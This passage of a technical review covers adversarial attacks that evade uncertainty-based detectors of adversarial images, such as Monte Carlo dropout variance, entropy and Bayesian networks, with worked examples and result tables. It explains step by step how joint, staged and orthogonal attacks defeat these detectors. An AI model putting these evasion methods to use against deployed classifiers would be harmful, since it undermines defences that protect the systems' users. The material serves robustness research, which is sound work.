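An average probability of 0.99 for the wrong class, t, is just enough to guarantee that an image passes Carlini and Wagner's version of the dropout detector, which had a threshold of 0.02. The entropy is then at most 3.4% of its maximum of 2.303. The variation ratio, which Rawat and colleagues also recorded, is at most 2%, because a network that predicts another class gives t a probability of at most 0.5, and no more than 2% of the networks can do that if the average is 0.99.

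These limits are worst cases. The variance comes close to 0.0199 if 99 networks out of 100 assign probability 1 to the wrong class and the last assigns probability 1 to a different one. If all 100 give identical probabilities, the variance is zero.

The attacker needs some margin because these formulas average over the networks that the detector draws, and the attacker can't know in advance which those will be. If 1% of dropout patterns lead to complete disagreement, a detector that makes 30 passes will draw at least one of them 26% of the time. Just one such pattern among the 30 raises the variance to 0.064, well above the threshold.

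A defender can lower the threshold, but the detector will then reject more normal images. For a variance threshold τ, an average probability above √(1 − τ) is always enough to pass, so a threshold of 0.002 raises this level from 0.99 to about 0.999.

Confident agreement on a wrong class thus defeats all three measures at any positive threshold. Experiments must show whether the attacker can produce that agreement within the perturbation budget. If the perturbation had no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a 7 with a picture of a 1, and the networks would be certain and correct. The defender hopes that the networks become certain of a new class only when the image really looks like that class. This seemed to be true of Li and Gal's network, which became sure that an image was a zero only once it looked like a zero.

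### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Feinman and colleagues' own results already gave reason to doubt this. BIM-A, which stopped as soon as the label changed, and BIM-B, which continued well past that point, both reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.57%, but they had nearly opposite effects on uncertainty:

| Dataset | Where the attack stopped | Average L2 distortion | Images whose uncertainty rose |
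|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | At the boundary | 2.62 | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Well past it | 5.37 | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | At the boundary | 0.48 | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Well past it | 2.14 | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a detector using only dropout variance would have rated almost all of the images from the longer attack as less suspicious than the originals. The longer attack moved images more than four times as far from the originals as the shorter one did. If uncertainty grew with distance from the data, as the off-manifold argument assumes, the longer attack should have been easier to detect.

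A better explanation is that the sampled networks tend to disagree near the decision boundary, where BIM-A stops. Further steps move the image into a region where the networks agree again, but on the wrong class. This can happen even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

Smith and Gal described the same side effect in general terms. An attack either lowers the probability of the original class or raises that of a chosen wrong class, and both tend to reduce the entropy of the prediction. With two classes, this is bound to happen once the label has changed, because whatever one class loses the other gains. With ten classes, it is only a tendency for untargeted attacks, since the lost probability could be spread over nine wrong classes. The smaller effect on MNIST shows that it isn't automatic. Feng and colleagues later found that PGD aimed only at accuracy also lowered uncertainty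 in several kinds of Bayesian network, but the single-step FGSM did not push uncertainty below its level on normal images.

The warning was easy to overlook because Feinman and colleagues' combined detector still did well against the longer attack, with an ROC-AUC of 0.954 on CIFAR-10. The detector also measured the density of training images around the input, which had fallen in 98.8% of cases, and it had been trained on examples of the same attack. But density was no more dependable than uncertainty in general. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack raised density for 80% of CIFAR-10 images.

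### Why randomly chosen networks make the same mistake

Sampling many networks helps only if they make different mistakes, and dropout may not make them different enough. In Feinman and colleagues' 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, dropout acted only after the last pooling layer, so the earlier layers computed the same features in every pass. If an attack distorted those features, every sampled network received the same distorted features and differed only in which ones dropout removed.

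As a simplified example of when this leads to disagreement, suppose there are two classes, the wrong one's logit is 10 higher, and this gap is the sum of contributions from 1,000 features. Dropout removes each feature with probability 0.5 and doubles those that remain, so a contribution of c becomes either 0 or 2c, with a standard deviation of |c|.

If each of the 1,000 features contributes 0.01, the average gap is 10 and its standard deviation is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3. Practically every sampled network then gives the wrong class a probability above 0.999. If instead 510 features contribute 0.5 each and the other 490 contribute −0.5 each, the average gap is still 10, but its standard deviation is about 16, and roughly a quarter of the sampled networks predict the other class.

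In this example, dropout variance measures whether the features point to the same class, not whether that class is correct. The numbers are only illustrative, because real features contribute unequally and later layers complicate the sum. But the example suggests that pushing an image further past the boundary can eliminate the disagreement by making more of the features point to the same class.

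### Entropy and mutual information on cats and dogs

Smith and Gal thought the choice of measure was part of the problem, and they expected mutual information to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones better than entropy does.

They tested this on MNIST with a variational autoencoder, which uses one network to compress an image into a few numbers and another to reconstruct an image from them. They blended pairs of digits from different classes halfway, using two methods. Averaging the pixels superimposes one digit on the other and gives an image unlike any in the training data. Averaging the compressed numbers gives a single digit that could plausibly belong to either class. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information distinguished them.

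Their main test used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a type of deep convolutional network, that had already been trained on ImageNet, and replaced its final layer with dropout followed by a new layer. All the earlier layers stayed fixed from one pass to the next. They estimated uncertainty from 20 passes and, like Feinman and colleagues, counted noisy copies as normal images. The published results for the dropout model were as follows, with ε on the scale of 0 to 255:

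| Attack | ε | Attack success rate | ROC-AUC, entropy | ROC-AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 90.0% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| FGSM | 5 | 56.3% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Momentum iterative method | 5 | 91.7% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| BIM | 10 | 91.7% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| FGSM | 10 | 54.7% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Momentum iterative method | 10 | 90.7% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Smith and Gal acknowledged that the model was usually more confident about the adversarial images than about normal ones, which gave entropy an ROC-AUC of 0.07. They suggested that the model found many of the normal photographs ambiguous. A defender could instead reject images with unusually low entropy, which would raise the ROC-AUC from 0.07 to 0.93 against this attack. But this would also reject the normal images that the model was surest about, and an attacker could respond by stopping the attack earlier.

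Mutual information was higher on adversarial images, even though entropy was much lower, because it measures how much the sampled networks disagree. Suppose two sampled networks give a normal photograph probabilities of 0.70 and 0.75 for "cat". The entropy is 0.59, but the networks nearly agree, so the mutual information is only 0.002. For an adversarial image with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.90, the entropy is just 0.20, but the mutual information is 0.034. A detector based on mutual information would rank these two images correctly. But if the attacker raises the second probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the mutual information falls to 0.002, about the same as for the photograph. None of the attacks in the table was designed to lower mutual information.

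The published results were already modest. An ROC-AUC of 0.73 means the detector ranks more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and against FGSM it was close to guessing. All six attacks also succeeded more often with dropout switched on, although Smith and Gal concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. For BIM at ε = 5, the success rate was 90.0% with dropout and 75.7% without. They noted that dropout had reduced this model's accuracy, perhaps because the dropout rate was too high. After Feng and colleagues later corrected errors in the code, no evidence of successful detection remained.

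### Confident regions far from the data

The most lasting part of Smith and Gal's paper is probably its attempt to find where dropout uncertainty fails. They trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST image into two numbers, so every point on a flat map corresponded to an image. They then generated images from points across the map and measured the dropout network's uncertainty about each one.

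Close to the training digits, the uncertainty looked reasonable. Further away, the network was very confident in some regions about images that were essentially nonsense, including a shapeless one that it classified as a 2. Smith and Gal called these regions holes. In other places far from the data, entropy was high but mutual information was low, so mutual information, which had done better on cats and dogs, missed unfamiliar images that entropy would have caught.

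In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) compared the dropout map with one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow method that comes closest to the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was uncertain at some points where dropout gave a mutual information of zero. This suggests that the approximation caused these holes and that exact Bayesian inference would have fewer of them. Gal and Smith also used the map for an attack that needs no gradients. They searched for points far from the training data where the model's uncertainty was low, then reconstructed the images at those points. About three quarters of a small sample of these images received a probability above 0.9 for some digit.

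Smith and Gal attributed wrong answers with low uncertainty to dropout covering only one mode of the posterior. A mode is a group of similar weight settings that fit the training data well, and a neural network's posterior can have many of them, far apart. Dropout training learns one set of weights, and each sampled network is that same set with some units switched off. Networks from another mode might classify an unfamiliar image differently, but dropout never samples them.

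The training objective does little to discourage this. Variational inference, which dropout approximates, chooses the distribution q that minimises its divergence from the posterior p:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(ω) / p(ω))]

Here ω is the weights, and the average is over values of ω drawn from q. Suppose the posterior has ten separate modes of equal probability and q reproduces one of them exactly. Within that mode, q is ten times as large as p, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. The nine missing modes add nothing, because q gives them zero probability. If q stretched across the gaps between modes, where p is almost zero, the divergence could be far larger.

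Smith and Gal addressed this with an ensemble of dropout models, hoping that each would settle in a different mode. The detector pools the dropout passes from all the models. Even a small ensemble removed some of the holes from the map. They cautioned that an ensemble would approximate the posterior well only if the modes were about equally probable and training was about equally likely to find each one.

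Gal and Smith ran an early test of the idea on images of cats and dogs with a different convolutional network. Against the momentum iterative method, the ROC-AUC for mutual information improved from 0.63 with one dropout model to 0.77 with five, but the attack again targeted only the classifier. The limits derived above apply to any collection of networks whose predictions the detector averages, including an ensemble. More varied networks can make it harder for an attacker to produce confident agreement on a wrong class, but if the attacker succeeds, the detector will accept the image.

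### Low uncertainty close to real inputs

The holes on the map contain images that resemble no digit, but an attacker limited to small changes has to stay close to a real digit. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for low uncertainty near real images. For each input, they searched for the smallest L2 change that would give a wrong class a confidence above 0.95 without raising the uncertainty above its original value.

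They ran the search on a Gaussian process because the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks varies too unevenly for a gradient-based search to work easily. They used five two-class tasks covering spam, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The search succeeded on every task, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. Most of the altered images still looked like the originals, but the task of telling trousers from ankle boots required much larger changes.

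Keeping the uncertainty low required very little extra distortion. For telling 3 from 8, the average distortion per input feature was 0.030, compared with 0.029 when the attacker aimed only for high confidence. For telling 1 from 9, it was 0.053 in both cases.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the same inputs to Bayesian neural networks, which the search had never used. The networks misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. But on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, the networks' uncertainty was generally low when they were right and high when they were wrong. The evidence consists of histograms for small two-class problems, with no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often a detector would fail. It does show that inputs that produce confident wrong answers with low uncertainty exist close to real data, and that they can transfer from one Bayesian model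 to another.

Missing modes seem to be only part of the explanation. The search first found these inputs on a Gaussian process, which doesn't use dropout and whose uncertainty barely rises near a training point. That is sensible for a model built on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar labels, but it gives no protection if the decision boundary wrongly passes between a training point and a nearby input.

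## How do attackers lower the detector's uncertainty?

The longer attack in Feinman and colleagues' experiments lowered dropout variance by accident. An attacker who knows about the detector can lower it deliberately, but the result depends heavily on how the attacker formulates the objective. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked the dropout detector using the same optimiser with two different joint objectives. One left 60% of the adversarial examples detectable, while the other succeeded 98% of the time. Their classifiers are long out of date, but the difference has a mathematical cause that later attackers have also had to deal with.

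### The dropout detector in 2017

Carlini and Wagner first tested an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Using more than 20 dropout passes made little difference. On examples from their own L2 attack, their version of the detector caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result was unusually good. Another detector in the study, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 81% of such CIFAR-10 examples but also rejected 28% of normal images. The comparison isn't exact, because Carlini and Wagner gave the dropout detector's false positive rate only for MNIST.

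Detection probably succeeds in part because an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input tends to stop near the decision boundary, where the sampled networks disagree.

They then gave the attacker perfect knowledge. Their first joint objective treats "detected" as one more class. If the classifier has N classes with logits Z₁ to Z_N, the extra class gets the logit

Z_{N+1}(x) = (1 + V(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

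where V is the dropout variance, τ is the threshold and the maximum runs over the original classes. Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 10 and τ is 0.02. With a variance of 0.07, the extra class has a logit of 10.5 and wins. With a variance of 0.01, its logit is 9.9 and it loses. The attacker can now run an ordinary targeted attack on the enlarged classifier. Any image that it assigns to the wrong class t is both misclassified and undetected.

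The same construction had worked every time against a detector that was a second neural network, raising the average MNIST distortion only from 2.05 to 2.31. But the dropout detector still caught 60% of the examples made this way.

Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector computing its variance from probabilities instead of logits. They had met the same problem when designing their 2016 attack, because no single constant c works throughout the search when the loss depends on probabilities.

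The search can get almost no guidance from the one network whose answer the attacker still has to change. Suppose there are two classes, and 29 of 30 sampled networks give the wrong class a probability close to 1. In the last network, the correct class still has a logit 10 higher than the wrong one, which is enough to keep the variance at 0.064. That network gives the wrong class a probability of only 0.00005, and narrowing the gap between its logits at first lowers the variance by only about 0.000006 per unit. Once the two logits are equal, the rate is more than 2,000 times higher.

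Their second objective leaves the variance out altogether. The attacker draws K random dropout patterns and fixes each one, which gives K ordinary networks. Let mⱼ(x′) be the margin of network j towards the wrong class, meaning the logit of class t minus the largest other logit. The attacker then minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ′(x′), with ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ max(−mⱼ(x′), −κ)

This is the loss from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, summed over the K networks. If enough fixed networks all classify the input as t, a network with a new dropout pattern very probably will too. Their slides describe the same idea as minimising the expected loss over the random networks.

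Agreement on a label doesn't guarantee low variance, because one network can give t a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99. The attacker can reduce the variance by raising κ, which requires a larger margin. With ten classes, a margin of 4.2 in every sampled network means that each gives t a probability of at least 0.88, which keeps the variance below 0.02.

### Three networks and two features

A toy case shows what the summed loss achieves. Suppose an input has two features, which the attacker changes by a and b, and there are two classes. Three sampled networks have the following margins towards the wrong class:

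| | Margin | No change | Change (0.5, 0.5) | Change (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | −1 + 3a + b | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 2 | −1 + a + b | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 3 | −1 − a + b | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dropout variance | | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| L2 distortion | | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

The average margin is −1 + a + b, and the smallest change that raises it to zero, the decision boundary, is 0.5 in each feature. The networks still disagree after this change, with probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 for the wrong class. The variance is 0.071, so a detector with a threshold of 0.02 rejects the input.

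Changing only the second feature, by 1, brings all three networks to the boundary together, so the variance is zero. This change is 41% longer, and no shorter one brings all three to the boundary.

A detector based on predictive entropy would still reject this input, since every network gives both classes a probability of 0.5. The attacker can lower the entropy by increasing b further, which raises all three margins at the same rate. At (0, 5.6), each network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99.

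The summed loss finds the point (0, 1) without ever measuring the variance. Take κ = 0, ignore the distortion term and follow the gradient in very small steps:

1. All three networks resist at first, and the steepest direction increases a and b equally.
2. At (0.25, 0.25), network 1 reaches the boundary and its term becomes zero. The effects of a on networks 2 and 3 cancel, so only b increases.
3. At (0.25, 0.75), network 2 reaches the boundary. Only network 3 still resists, so the search lowers a and raises b until it arrives at (0, 1).

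The cap at −κ is essential here. Without it, the summed loss is the average margin times −3, and the search keeps increasing a and b equally. Networks 1 and 2 become ever more certain of the wrong class while network 3's margin stays at −1, so the variance climbs towards 0.24.

This also explains why Carlini and Wagner can add up losses over networks, even though Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction instead of the average of the losses. Feng and colleagues' warning is justified for cross-entropy. Suppose two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. The average loss is high, at 4.66, but the average prediction is 0.45 and only just wrong. If both networks give the correct class 0.1, the average loss is only 2.30, although the average prediction is clearly wrong and the networks agree. An attacker who maximises the average cross-entropy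 would therefore choose the first attack, even though the second is more effective. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids this problem because it caps how much any one network can contribute.

### What the attack cost

With the summed loss, the attack fooled the dropout defence 98% of the time. On MNIST, its results were:

| Target of the attack | Success rate | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with no detector | not given | 2.05 |
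| Dropout detector, perfect knowledge | 98% | 3.68 |
| Dropout detector, limited knowledge | 90% | 3.68 |
| Dropout detector, limited knowledge, stronger change | 98% | 4.23 |

The detector raised the distortion an attack needed on MNIST by 80%, to a level that people were beginning to notice. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose to 1.1, about five times the baseline, but Carlini and Wagner still described the change as entirely imperceptible. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 1.1 would shift each colour value by about 5 on the scale of 0 to 255, less than the dataset's standard budget of 8.

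Carlini and Wagner said that evading the dropout detector took more distortion than evading any other defence they tested. On MNIST, however, their figures show that it took slightly less than the 3.81 needed for the density detector. The density detector was ineffective on CIFAR-10, so the dropout detector was better overall.

For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner trained two models on different parts of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The examples transferred at a high rate, which isn't surprising because even a perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool networks whose dropout patterns haven't been drawn yet. Carlini and Wagner considered this a success for the defence, since it made an attack with full knowledge nearly as hard as one without it. They thought it also explained the large increase in distortion on CIFAR-10,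 where examples that transfer between models need about four times the distortion of those that don't.

Their figures, however, give no sign that the detector made attacks harder for someone who had to rely on transfer anyway. When they attacked an MNIST classifier with no detector by transfer alone, they reached the same 98% success rate with an average distortion of 5.1, more than the 4.23 they needed against the dropout detector. The two experiments may have used different networks, and a better transfer attack might have lowered the 5.1.

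They concluded that dropout was the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and they considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They wrote that a randomised detector might work if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks. The attack on dropout almost always succeeded, so their conclusion rests on the extra distortion it needed. A fivefold increase could matter if the attacker has to keep distortion under a strict limit, but it makes little difference if the altered image only has to look normal.

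### Detectors that combine several signals

Feinman and colleagues' full detector combined dropout variance with density, but Carlini and Wagner treated these as separate defences and never attacked the combination.

Their attack on the density detector worked in two phases. They first found an ordinary adversarial example x̂, then used it as the starting point for a second search with an extra loss term:

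max(−log K(x′) − η, 0)

Here K is the density and η is the median of −log K on the training data. The term becomes zero once the image has a higher density than half the training images. Splitting the search this way allowed one constant c for causing the error and another for hiding it.

An attacker could target the full detector by adding this term to the summed loss. On CIFAR-10, this would probably add little distortion, because the ordinary attack usually raised the density anyway. On MNIST, the attacker would need a distortion of at least 3.81, the amount required to defeat the density measure alone, and perhaps enough to make the change obvious. These are guesses, since neither paper reports such an experiment.

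The closest test was by He, Wei and colleagues (2017), who combined three detectors for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Defeating all three raised the average distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. But the combination included only the density half of Feinman and colleagues' method, alongside two neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. Examples built to fool one of those networks also fooled the density detector in more than 90% of cases, so the density detector added very little.

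A later review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), tested density and dropout together, but only against standard attacks. The combined detector did well against BIM and the L-infinity version of PGD on three datasets, but its results were medium to poor against the other attacks that used full access to the classifier. This work therefore still lacks an adaptive attack on the full detector, though a detector that does poorly against some standard attacks is unlikely to resist one designed to evade it.

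He and colleagues also attacked a defence that relies on disagreement between separately trained networks. The defence combines one general classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the classes, and treats an image as suspicious if too few of them vote for the same answer. They summed the Carlini-Wagner loss over the general classifier and every specialist that could answer with the target class. On MNIST, they found an adversarial example for every image they tried, and all the relevant networks voted for the wrong class. The average distortion was 2.50, which is 81% higher than the 1.38 for a single network. The increase for dropout on MNIST was almost the same, but the baselines differ and the match may be a coincidence.

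The designers trained the specialists to cover the mistakes that adversarial examples most often cause, but the attack needed less distortion for those mistakes, an average of 1.86. Similar classes evidently remained easy to confuse, even for networks trained to tell them apart.

### When a weighted sum fails

Carlini and Wagner's summed loss contains no measure of uncertainty. The more obvious approach is to put the detector's measure into the objective, with a weight λ that sets its importance. For a detector based on entropy, the attacker would maximise

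L(x′, y) − λH(x′)

where L is the classification loss and H is the predictive entropy. The difficulty is that the two terms can oppose each other at the start of the search.

Consider two classes and a single margin m towards the wrong class, which has probability p. With cross-entropy as the loss, the objective changes with m at the rate

p · [1 + λm(1 − p)]

Once m is positive, both terms push the margin up. While m is negative, the entropy term pushes it down, because a network that is still right becomes more certain as the image moves deeper into the correct class. The search moves towards the boundary only if λ is below 1/(|m|(1 − p)), which is 1.37 at a margin of −1, 0.20 at −5 and 0.10 at −10. With λ = 0.5, the attack would work on an image that starts close to the boundary, but it would make the classifier more confident in the correct label for one that starts further away.

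This probably helps explain why Sheikholeslami and colleagues' adaptive attack did so badly, since it took only one step, from the original image, where the two goals conflict most.

Choosing a very small λ avoids the conflict at the start, but the attacker may then neglect the detector later, when the label is already wrong and the sampled networks still disagree. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem for detectors in general in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The attacker doesn't know in advance which weights will work, and in the worst case no single weight works throughout the attack. In the typical failure, which they call perturbation waste, the attacker uses up the budget by satisfying one goal far more than necessary while the other remains unmet. For example, an image that the detector scores as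 completely ordinary is useless to the attacker if the classifier still labels it correctly.

### Constraints and stages

Attackers can instead require that the uncertainty not rise above its original value, as Grosse and colleagues did in their 2018 attack on Gaussian processes. With this constraint, they don't have to choose a weight for the uncertainty. The constraint added very little distortion on the image tasks. The relative increase was larger on the spam task, where the average change per feature rose from 0.006 to 0.008.

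The limits in the previous section help explain why lowering the uncertainty was easy. The search also aimed for a confidence of 0.95 in the wrong class. In a two-class problem, an average probability that high already limits the summed variance to at most 0.095, so meeting the confidence constraint also removes much of the uncertainty. The two constraints weren't equivalent, however. When Grosse and colleagues compared the altered images with ones optimised for confidence alone, some pixels seemed to matter only for the uncertainty.

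On Bayesian neural networks, the transferred examples caused confident errors more often than examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack did. That comparison favors the constrained search, because Grosse and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0.7. With two classes, this setting requires a probability of only 0.67 on the wrong answer, so other networks would probably be unsure. A larger κ would have made the comparison fairer.

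This kind of constrained optimisation suits a small, smooth model, and Grosse and colleagues fitted their Gaussian processes to only 750 examples. Feng and colleagues attacked neural networks with a simpler procedure called PGD+, which deals with the two goals one after the other:

1. Run 40 steps of PGD to raise the classification loss, using the model's own prediction on the original image as the label.
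2. Continue from the resulting image with 40 steps that lower the predictive entropy, staying within the perturbation budget around the original image.

Each step averages over ten sampled networks. Since the attacker starts from the model's prediction, the procedure doesn't require the true label.

The order matters because of the formula above. Once the first 40 steps have pushed the image across the boundary, lowering the entropy generally moves it deeper into the wrong class. If those steps don't push it across, the remaining ones make the model more certain of the right answer, and the attack on that image fails. Feng and colleagues found PGD+ more effective than using all 80 steps to attack accuracy or a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty. In most of their tests, PGD+ made Bayesian networks perform well below random rejection.

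TransferPGD+ is a variant for the cats-and-dogs model that Smith and Gal used. On that model, some gradients shrank during the first stage of the attack. The variant switches dropout off for that stage so that the attacker has to fool only one ordinary network. It then switches dropout on again to lower the uncertainty. Like the limited-knowledge attack, TransferPGD+ relies on sampled networks making similar mistakes.

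PGD+ is well suited to attacking entropy, but it could fail against a detector that measures only disagreement. In the toy case, suppose the first stage ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the average margin is zero. The three margins differ from one another only through a, so the variance falls fastest when the attacker reduces a and leaves b alone. That leads to (0, 0.5), where all three margins are −0.5. The networks now agree perfectly, but on the correct class, so the attacker has lost the wrong label.

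### Steps that don't undo each other

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent this. In selective gradient descent, the attacker checks the classifier's label before each step. The attacker then uses the step to try to fool the classifier if it doesn't yet give the target label, or the detector if it does. Because each step uses only one gradient, the sizes of the two gradients no longer need to match.

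In the toy case, this attack would zigzag. A step that reduces a makes the networks agree more but loses the label, and the next step must raise both a and b to recover it. Each pair of steps moves the input a little closer to (0, 1), but much of the movement cancels out.

Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that would do damage. Let u be the direction that helps with the current goal and v the direction that helps with the other one. The attacker moves along

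u − (u·v / ‖v‖²) v

which is at right angles to v, so a small step has almost no effect on the other goal. At (0.5, 0.5), the direction that lowers the variance is (−1, 0), and the one that raises the average margin is (1, 1). Subtracting the shared part leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The input then slides along the boundary to (0, 1), keeping the average margin at zero while the variance falls from 0.071 to nothing. If the two directions are exact opposites, however, nothing is left after the subtraction and the attacker makes no progress.

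Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors that no one had previously broken. Every attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the detector's false positive rate was 5%, with a budget of 0.01 on the scale of 0 to 1:

| What the detector looks for | Earlier tests | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of trapdoors planted during training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
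| Unusual activations in the classifier's dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Differences between the outputs of two classifiers | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Unusual relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | not tested | 98.8% |

With the more common budget of 0.031, every attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. At the smaller budget, neither method was consistently better, and on the second detector the orthogonal attack succeeded less than half as often as the selective one. The authors advised against applying the technique blindly to new defences.

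None of these detectors uses dropout or a Bayesian model, so the results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty-based detection. The third detector is the closest to an uncertainty-based one because it resembles measuring disagreement in an ensemble of two. It passes the image to the original classifier and to a second one that first applies a wavelet transform, and it rejects the image if their predictions differ too much. Its designers likewise expected adversarial examples to lie near boundaries that the two classifiers would place differently. Both attacks found images on which the classifiers made the same mistake.

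Defenders have since used joint attacks to train detectors as well as to test them. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains a detector against an attacker who repeatedly alters images to fool it. In *USAD* (2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues report that their detector, which looks for unusual uncertainty across a batch of inputs, withstood an adaptive attack.

### Choosing the whole prediction

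The two goals sometimes reduce to one. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker specify the entire prediction that the model should make. They describe PGD+ as a heuristic and replace its stages with a single objective. If q is the distribution over classes that the attacker wants and p̄ is the model's averaged prediction, the attacker minimises

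KL(q‖p̄) = Σₖ q(k) log(q(k) / p̄(k))

within the perturbation budget. Suppose q puts all its probability on the wrong class t. The sum then reduces to −log p̄(t), the ordinary loss of a targeted attack on the averaged prediction. As p̄(t) approaches 1, the entropy, the mutual information and the dropout variance must all approach zero. An attacker who can reach that point needs neither a weight nor a separate uncertainty term.

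For each class, the gradient is the average gradient of the probability across the sampled networks, divided by the average probability. With a limited number of networks, this ratio is biased even if the estimate of each average is unbiased. Arce and colleagues correct for this by combining estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes. The attacker only needs to draw samples from the model, so the method also works when the exact posterior cannot be computed. It applies to both regression and classification, and the attacker can also use it to raise uncertainty.

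This objective depends only on the averaged prediction, which is a limitation when the attacker's budget is too small to reach near-certainty. Suppose the attacker can raise the average probability of the wrong class only to 0.6 in a two-class problem. Two sampled networks might both give that class 0.6, or one might give it 1 and the other 0.2. The objective has the same value in both cases, but the dropout variance is zero in the first and 0.32 in the second. To evade a variance detector, the attacker would have to add a term for disagreement, and would again have two goals to balance.

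## Do better uncertainty estimates resist the attack?

Attackers have mostly defeated detectors that use Monte Carlo dropout, a crude approximation of the posterior that saves computation. A defender could reasonably argue that a better approximation would detect the attack, since Gal and Smith found regions where models were confident with dropout but not with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Feng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on four kinds of Bayesian neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo resisted the attack better than methods that need less computation, but it beat random rejection on only one of the two datasets they tried it on. Their networks were small and the results are now dated, though researchers have since reported a similar weakness in CLIP, a much larger model.

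### Four approximations under attack

Besides Monte Carlo dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Feng and colleagues tested two forms of variational inference:

- Parameter-space variational inference gives every weight its own bell-shaped distribution and treats the weights as independent.
- Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the functions that the network computes, not over its weights. Feng and colleagues considered it the state of the art among approximations.

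Feng and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which has MNIST's format but shows clothing. The L-infinity budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. In each test, half the images were normal and half were adversarial. The detector averaged the predictions of 100 sampled networks and rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy. They found no evidence that measuring disagreement among the networks would have worked better.

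Average selective accuracy, the reported metric, runs from about 12.5 to 87.5 in this setting. These limits assume that the model labels every normal image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, so its accuracy is 50% before the detector rejects anything. A perfect detector removes the attacked images first, and accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are rejected. If the rise is linear, accuracy averages 75% over the first half of the rejection rates and 100% over the second, or 87.5% overall. The worst possible detector removes the normal images first, and the same reasoning gives 12.5%. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50% throughout.

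The lines are slightly curved, however. After a perfect detector has rejected 25 images out of 100, 50 of the remaining 75 are correct, which is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The exact limits are 50 + 50 log 2 = 84.7 and 50 − 50 log 2 = 15.3. A score of 20 is therefore even closer to the worst possible result than it is on the original scale.

The table gives the scores under PGD, which targets only the label, and under PGD+, which then lowers the entropy as well:

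| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Parameter-space inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Function-space inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

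All the approximations did far worse than random rejection, even when the attacker ignored the detector. On CIFAR-10, attacking the entropy as well (PGD+) barely changed the scores, because PGD alone had already made the networks' predictions more certain for attacked images than for normal ones. For dropout on MNIST, PGD+ was slightly less effective than PGD, but the margins of error overlapped.

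A weaker test, the single-step FGSM, would have supported the defenders, with scores from 62 to 89 across the three datasets. This is partly because FGSM left many images correctly labelled, including 44% of the CIFAR-10 images given to the function-space network. PGD left at most 7% correct for any of the Bayesian networks in the table. Ordinary networks did about equally badly, so any protection from using a Bayesian network had to come from the detector.

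### What the quality of the estimate changes

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's large lead supports part of the defenders' reply. On MNIST, its score of 60.2 under PGD+ is about 30% of the way from random rejection to perfect detection. On FashionMNIST, its score of 41.3 is well above the others, but rejecting images at random would still have worked better.

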